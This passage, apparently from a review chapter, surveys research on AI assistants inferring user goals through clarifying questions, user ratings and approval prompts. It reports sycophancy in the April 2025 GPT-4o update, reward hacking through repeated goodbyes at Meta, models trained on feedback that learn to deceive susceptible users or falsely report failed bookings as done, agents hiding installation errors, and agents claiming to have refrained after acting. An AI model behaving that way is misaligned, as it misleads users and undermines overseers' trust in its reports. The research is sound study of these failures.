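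The method clearly lost twice, both times when the cost per question was highest. With Gemini on the guessing games, it scored 1.38 at a cost of 0.10, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so unless the result was due to chance, the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

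### REVOIR and the option of being corrected

So far the assistant has had one chance to act, but a user who gets the wrong table can often say so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a method called REVOIR, which treats the conversation as an assistance game and uses a language model to simulate the user.

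One of their tests uses ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. REVOIR handles such a question in five steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might have meant and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Scaled to add up to 1, these scores are the belief.
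2. The model drafts a reply and scores how well it would serve each candidate intent. The weighted average is the reward it expects from replying now.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it plays the user with each of the candidate intents and invents an answer.
4. After each invented answer, it updates the belief, drafts a new reply and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
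5. It asks the best question if that value is higher than the value of replying now. Otherwise it replies.

The scores in steps 2 and 4 are a proxy reward, because the model has no access to the right answer. If the user can object to a bad reply, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of replying now. It estimates how likely a correction is from the probability that its leading guess about the user's intent is wrong.

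The Luigi's example shows when this makes a question pointless. Suppose a wrong booking is easy to change, the user always notices it, and a correction costs the user c_fix. The two options are then worth

ask first: 10 − c

book the centre and wait for a correction: 10 − 0.3 × c_fix

An assistant that asks always makes the user answer a question, while one that books straight away needs correcting only 30% of the time. If a correct booking is worth 10, a question subtracts 1 and a correction subtracts 2, then booking straight away is worth 9.4 on average and asking is worth 9. Asking is better if a correction subtracts more than about 3.3, perhaps because the restaurant keeps a deposit, or if users often miss the mistake. If they notice only half of the wrong bookings, booking straight away is worth 7 + 0.15 × (10 − 2) = 8.2.

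On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions of its own when the simulated user could correct its reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave it a budget of words that the user was willing to read and write, and penalised only messages that exceeded it. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest budget, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its reply was final. When the user could object, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers scored slightly better. A version based on information gain asked about nine questions when its reply was final and 8.5 when the user could object.

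Answer quality improved only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.62 when it saw the reference answer and only had to reword it. REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.57, about the same as an ordinary agent prompted to reason and then either ask or answer. When corrections were allowed, REVOIR matched that agent's score with about half as many questions and corrections in total.

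The results were stronger in household planning, where a simulated robot cooks for someone with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of people whose profiles it had as examples and 56% for people it had never seen. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the example profiles, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

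Each question in this test lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. Asking was therefore worthwhile if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by as little as 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR asked so few questions mainly because it predicted that most answers would not change the plan. The test provides little evidence about how it would treat a user who hates being asked.

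Increasing general reasoning effort didn't produce the same judgment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ordinary agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent hardly ever asked for clarification, and its accuracy rose only a little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their first interpretation of the question.

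When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. With some reasoning turned on, such answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every reading is sensible when the user only has to skim a list, but it doesn't work for actions such as booking a restaurant, where the user wants a table at only one branch.

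These results are less certain because the users were simulated. Nine people read some of the conversations, imagined themselves as the user, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, including some that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore send fewer corrections than REVOIR relies on, and some of the missing corrections would have been useful.

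REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user answered one question in five with a reply like "Just go with your best guess." However, it considers only one question at a time, so it can miss a pair of questions that would help only together, just as the bandit agent never looked because a single look couldn't change its decision.

### How often agents guess

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested how 17 models behave without a special method for deciding when to hold back. They used an automated pipeline of language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools such as email, file storage and booking systems. One task in each pair is clear, and the other is nearly identical but contains a reason to hold back, such as a missing detail or a request with two readings. The agent passes the second task if it asks for clarification or explicitly refuses.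 Because either response counts, the scores on these tasks are an upper limit on how often the agents asked.

On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the clear tasks and 59% of the others. The table shows how often some of the models correctly held back, counting only the pairs where they had handled the clear version.

| Model | A required detail is missing | The request is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
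| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 22% |

The best results among all 17 models were 76% when a detail was missing and 67% when the request was ambiguous, so even the best agents failed about a quarter of the time in the first case and a third in the second. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

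The failures varied in how much harm they did. Across all the tasks with a reason to hold back, agents went ahead without objection 20% of the time. In another 18% they stopped short of the action but never told the user why. In 3% they took the action and then said they had refrained. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. That mistake is harder to correct than the one in the Luigi's example, because the original seat may be gone.

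An assistant that weighed the stakes would be more careful with tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than with tasks that only produce a report. Liu and colleagues found that when agents should have declined or asked, they did so in 63% of the tasks that change something and 62% of those that only produce a report. Newer models weren't reliably better. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at recognising when to stop.

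### Training a model to ask

Training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which didn't specify a year. Before this training, with a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, the model requested clarification on 41% of the clear questions but only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Afterwards it did so on 26% of the clear questions and 87% of the ambiguous ones.

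The CIGAsk method adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first scores each clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. The second depends on whether the user's original question is ambiguous. If it is, the model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for not asking. If it is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. Both rewards require information that normally only the user has, so a second language model plays a user whose intent is known.

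The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and about 84% of the questions in this data set are clear. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three-fifths of its requests would be unnecessary.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The reward is how much the customer's answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the customer's true goal. The simulated customer gives details only in response to a specific question. With a more forthcoming customer, the model could earn the reward with vague questions and wouldn't learn to ask good ones. Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about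 1.2 questions per task.

One of these agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without asking questions and 17.8% of the time with them. Even when it received the customer's complete goal at the start, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than not knowing the goal, so asking questions could help it only a little.

Allowing more questions helped up to a point, after which success levelled off or fell. In theory it shouldn't fall, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a standard proof that information never lowers such a decision-maker's expected payoff. But a language model reads the whole conversation before each action, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra exchanges distract it. An unnecessary question can therefore make a real assistant's result worse as well as annoy the user.

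### What a question costs a person

The rule at the start of this section requires a query cost, which the researchers chose themselves in these experiments. Dong and colleagues used values between 0.01 and 0.20 per question and kept the cost constant from the first question to the tenth, which they acknowledge is a simplification. REVOIR penalized long messages in one test and applied almost no penalty in the other. CIGAsk has only the fixed penalty for asking about a clear question. Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't account for the user's time, and none of the experiments simulated a user in a hurry.

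Only a real user knows what a question costs them. Suppose two users each ask an assistant to book a table at Luigi's, and a truthful answer to a question is worth 3 to each. The question costs the first user 1 and the second, who is driving, 5. The assistant should ask the first user and book at once for the second, for an average gain of 1 over never asking. If the designer sets the cost at 2 for both, the assistant asks both. The first user gains 2 and the second loses 2, so the average gain is zero.

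Researchers were working on this problem long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. A classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting scheduled, and the program then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Each of these actions had one utility if the user wanted the help and another if not.

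| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is worth p, doing nothing is worth 1 − p, and asking is worth 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p). The program should do nothing if p is below 27%, act if it is above 78%, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted question is worth only 0.5 instead of 0.7, the program should do nothing if p is below 38%.

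LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or simply set the two thresholds. This one-time effort can improve many later decisions. But Horvitz noted that the harm of an unwanted action depends on how absorbed the user is in another task, so a fixed setting will sometimes be wrong. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) addresses the same problem for notifications, weighing the harm of interrupting someone against the harm of delaying the message.

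Horvitz also studied when users were ready for help by recording how long several of them looked at a message before opening the calendar themselves. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and in one user's data it ranged up to several seconds. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers, and it could learn a separate pattern for each person. The measurements show when an offer is least likely to get in the way, but not how much a badly timed one lowers the reward.

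In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to clarifying questions from a language-model assistant. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. The researchers had prepared the three recommendations in advance. One met every stated requirement, and each of the others broke one, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

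Participants said they welcomed the questions. Those who answered them reported feeling better understood and more satisfied with the assistant, but they also checked its work less.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

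Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable. Participants who answered questions got a recommendation that mostly matched what they had just asked for, while the other group got options the program picked at random. Those who answered questions also reported noticing fewer of the faults, 40% compared with 50%, but that difference could be due to chance.

A comparison within the group that answered questions gives more direct evidence of misplaced confidence. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often (23% versus 37%). The questions were about preferences and unrelated to the broken requirement. Random options may explain some of this gap too, since people might look harder at a part of the plan they already dislike.

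A cost that counts only the user's time and annoyance would miss this effect. Earlier experiments that Zheng and colleagues cite did find that questions can burden users. In one, poor clarifying questions hindered people's searches, and in another, questions raised trust but demanded more mental effort. But in the new experiment, people spent less time reviewing the recommendation after answering questions, so a cost based on reviewing time would count the lost scrutiny as a benefit.

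The value-of-information rule could include the user's lost scrutiny in the query cost. Suppose one recommendation in five contains a fault and each fault the user accepts loses 10 points. If questions raise the acceptance of faulty recommendations by 13 percentage points, they lose 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26 points per task. This loss hardly matters when an answer is worth 3 points, but it rules out many questions of small value. Reduced scrutiny also affects methods such as REVOIR, which rely on the user to catch mistakes, but their simulated users object to a bad answer just as readily after five questions as after none.

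## ChatGPT in April 2025 and training on volunteered ratings

A clarifying question takes up the user's time before anything has gone wrong. Chat services can get feedback with less demand on users from the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, as part of a larger update. It withdrew the update within days because the new model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

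OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects the model's behavior. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

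The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test before launch measured. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

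OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore tested the model partly on the same kind of ratings it had just rewarded in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings for that reason alone.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

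OpenAI then announced that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testers more say, and let some volunteers try new models early. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

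OpenAI is definite about the model's behaviour, the added reward, the test results and the decision to launch, but much less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have" combined to produce it. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested the ratings' effect directly. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the ratings, but OpenAI didn't establish that they caused the incident.

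### How flattery can win on ratings

A rating takes one tap and doesn't interrupt the user, but it records only what the user thinks at that moment. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may not find out for months whether the answer was right. Most people never rate a reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. Users can also give a reply a thumbs-up because it is pleasant, even if it doesn't do what they needed.

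Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people ask a chatbot to check their business plans for serious flaws. The chatbot answers the first 1,000 frankly and flatters the second 1,000, and half of the plans in each group have a serious flaw. In the first group, it correctly clears the 500 sound plans and finds the flaw in 200 of the other 500. In the second group, it praises every plan, so it is right only about the 500 sound ones.

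| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose goal it meets | 700 | 500 |
| Thumbs-up | 28 | 80 |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 10 |
| No rating | 942 | 910 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 48% | 89% |

The flattering reply gets much better ratings even though it helps 200 fewer people. People with flawed plans don't yet know the praise was wrong, and some who got useful criticism resent it.

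The same example shows how changes that look harmless alone could go wrong together. Suppose the main reward is the share of users served, which is 0.70 for the frank reply and 0.50 for the flattering one. If the designer adds 0.3 times the thumbs-up share, the frank reply still scores higher, by about 0.84 to 0.77. If a different change instead makes the main reward less sensitive, so that the replies score 0.65 and 0.55, the frank reply also scores higher. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, by about 0.82 to 0.79. This fits OpenAI's suspicion, but OpenAI didn't publish the weights that would confirm it.

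### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta ran a more controlled test on its own chatbot. Users of Meta AI can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

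| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which Meta trained on annotators' judgments. At the highest weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280, but the training changed how the chatbot talked to all users.

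The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart as they leave, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of those questions were probably stock phrases like "How can I help you further?", but a reward that discourages questions is a poor fit for a system that needs to learn what its user wants.

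Hearts do carry some information, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. The reward model's predictions also matched the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts, and a measure that tracks satisfaction well can stop doing so once a model is trained to increase it. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether people come back, are harder to predict from a reply, which makes OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction more difficult.

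### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took this kind of training further. They simulated the users because the experiment could have harmed real ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its replies on their behalf, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They wrote four kinds of scenario, with about 128,000 different openings, in which harmful behaviour could earn better ratings.

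The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user wanted approval for it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with extreme political views. In the fourth scenario, the model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed with an error the user couldn't see.

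At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that most users gave sensible ratings and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2%, the model learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest.

A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply gains one point with them and loses one with anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would eliminate it, but giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02. To target them, the model needs only a clue to who they are. In the main experiment, the background text hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them in a version without that hint.

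The usual remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

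Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The kind of sycophancy test OpenAI promised should detect a model that flatters everyone, but it could miss one that flatters only some users.

These experiments show what training can find, but they don't show how often it happens in practice. The researchers told the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They didn't measure how many real people would give such ratings, but they argue that training could find harmful behavior even if very few did.

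### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

The false booking earned good ratings because the user couldn't see the tool's error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, noting that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read. The restaurant guide couldn't see the caller's goal, whereas here the user knows the goal but can't see everything the system did.

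In their main example, an agent installs software and the user judges the work from a log. The agent can run the installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. The following numbers are invented. A working installation is worth 5, making no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. The installation works half the time, and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors.

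Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5 on average. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0. But when the agent hides an error, the user sees a log with no mention of the installation. If the user thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, they value this blank log at −2.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 1.25, so training on the user's judgments teaches the agent to hide errors. Training would teach it to install normally only if the user were more than 80% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

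A user who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message. If the user tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want to read.

Lang and colleagues proved that these two failures cover all the cases in their model, provided that the same events always produce the same log. If the policy that looks best to the user isn't truly the best, and the best one doesn't look best, then the learned policy shows at least one of what they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, it makes the user overestimate its work more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that the user underestimates its work less.

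A designer who knows what users infer from each log can correct for those inferences in training. In four tests with a simulated user, standard training never found the best policy, while training with this correction found it in three. It failed in the fourth because ordinary successes and successes with error-hiding left the same log, so the user's judgments couldn't show how much each was worth separately. The correction also requires knowing the user's beliefs, which real designers would have to estimate.

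### Reactions in conversation logs

People also react without pressing a button, by rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, copying the answer or leaving. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017) proposed inferring what each user values from such behaviour. They tried this on 4,694 visits to interactive displays in an archaeological museum and inferred, for example, that displays about death were worth more to children than to adults. But they inferred one reward for each age group, not for each visitor.

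Much of the recent work uses WildChat, an archive of about a million conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share their logs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more feedback, with about 36% of follow-ups repeating the request with some clarification or criticism. The two papers probably define feedback differently, since adding a detail to a request doesn't necessarily mean the first reply was bad.

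Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies clicks, copies and skips. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't may have liked it just as much, so the data never show for certain that an answer failed. Some replies also attract reactions more easily than others. For instance, people are more likely to copy good code than good advice. Wang and colleagues report that a reward model can be accurate if it corrects for both problems.

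*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements greatly improve predictions of which reply a person prefers. Users give these signals without effort, but those who don't know what their movements convey can't correct a misreading.

Explicit reactions can also be misleading. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints in a training set of about 186,000 examples. Their smaller reward model chose the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, compared with 28.5% without it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that users also praised models that had given in to harmful requests.

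Politeness also distorts feedback, as it did with the Cambridge callers. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small assistants every night on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. One judge, which was given only the simulated user's request and reaction, wrongly counted polite thanks after a failure as approval. Three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed after the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants that used it stayed close to those trained on true outcomes, though their performance later declined.

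In Kongsilp's customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request in the database. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix this, because users don't react to failures they don't know about.

### Whether complaints improve a model

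Several studies report gains from training on logged reactions. Jin and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite replies that users had been unhappy with, guided by the users' follow-up messages, and then trained it to prefer the rewrites. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones in 52.0% of cases, up from 32.5% before training. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

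Users' messages account for only part of this gain. When the model wrote new replies without seeing the follow-ups, the same training brought it to 46.3%. The researchers also used a reward model to discard poor examples. Without that filter, training on the users' messages gained only 2.5 points.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need no rewrites. They have the model reconsider each word or part of a word in its old reply, with the user's next message in view:

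training signal = log(probability given the next message) − log(probability without it)

If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint makes the extra words less probable, and training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns little. Training on 14,000 conversations that contained feedback raised an eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard test from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7%, and results on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly.

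Liu and colleagues had more mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini replace replies that users had complained about, showing it either the complaint as well or only the original request, and trained small models on the replacements. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On longer, more detailed requests, it lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38, below the untrained model's 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

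Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers judge the results. They had models improve 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. When only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a judge that hadn't seen the complaint chose that version over the other in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

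A judge given only the first request lacks the information in the second message. In a direct comparison, Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the reply written with the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when given the complaint too. So the missing information explains much of the poor results, though even with the complaint, the model didn't favor that reply.

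Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each problem was fixed. This is a weakness of their measure, because on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, in which the researchers took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. In that experiment, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

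This is good evidence that a model can learn something from a complaint that it wouldn't have worked out alone. A complaint is also the only signal that comes from the person who holds the goal. Even in April 2025, OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it realised that the update had gone wrong.

Much of what users reveal helps only in serving that same user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A system trying to learn that user's hidden goal needs this remark, but the researchers removed such feedback because they wanted lessons that would apply to everyone asking the same question. Their filter kept only 47.9% of the feedback it examined.

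Kleine Buening and colleagues tested learning of this kind with simulated users who had particular tastes, such as short and casual replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When a user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. But the method doesn't distinguish a user with a harmless preference from one who is steering the model toward unsafe behaviour. Williams and colleagues add that a model which adapts to each person could behave harmfully with just one of them, and tests on the general population wouldn't detect it.

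## Claude Code and the cost of approving each action

A user can rate a reply only after receiving it, but an approval prompt lets the user refuse an action before it can do harm. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes a task described in ordinary words and reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before each command or file change and waited for approval.

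The programmer's hidden goal includes leaving alone everything they would not want the agent to touch. Nobody lists all of that when asking for a bug fix, so each approval prompt is a question about one small part of it.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also described approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the acceptance rate had reached 97% by August.

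### What a high acceptance rate can hide

If 93% of the proposed actions are what the user wants, a perfect reviewer will accept 93% of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the prompts are useless, or even that users have stopped reading them.

Suppose two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, 70 of which propose harmful actions. The first reads every prompt and refuses those 70. The second refuses 70 at random without reading any, which stops about five harmful actions and 65 good ones. Both accept 93% of prompts. Prompts could be worth having even at a 99.9% acceptance rate, if the one refused action in a thousand would have erased a company's database.

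Telling the two programmers apart requires knowing the right answer to some of the prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

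The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. That could explain why they caught so few commands overall. It doesn't explain the decline, because they had just as little to lose at the start.

A survey of working developers suggests that even careful people often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to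 approve without close review (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and face more prompts, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these figures rely on people's own reports of their habits.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also identifies delivery pressure and warns against interpreting repeated approvals as growing trust. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script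 looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

A user can know what they want and still be unable to tell whether a command serves that goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it, including which commands to run). Approval prompts mostly concern execution decisions, which users otherwise usually leave to the agent.

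Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also contains more to object to. If every plan had 16 steps and each step had an independent 3% chance of being unacceptable, users would reject 39% of plans without being any more attentive.

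### Why an uncertain agent should accept a veto

The theoretical case for approval prompts comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyzes when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

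The robot wants whatever is best for the person. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

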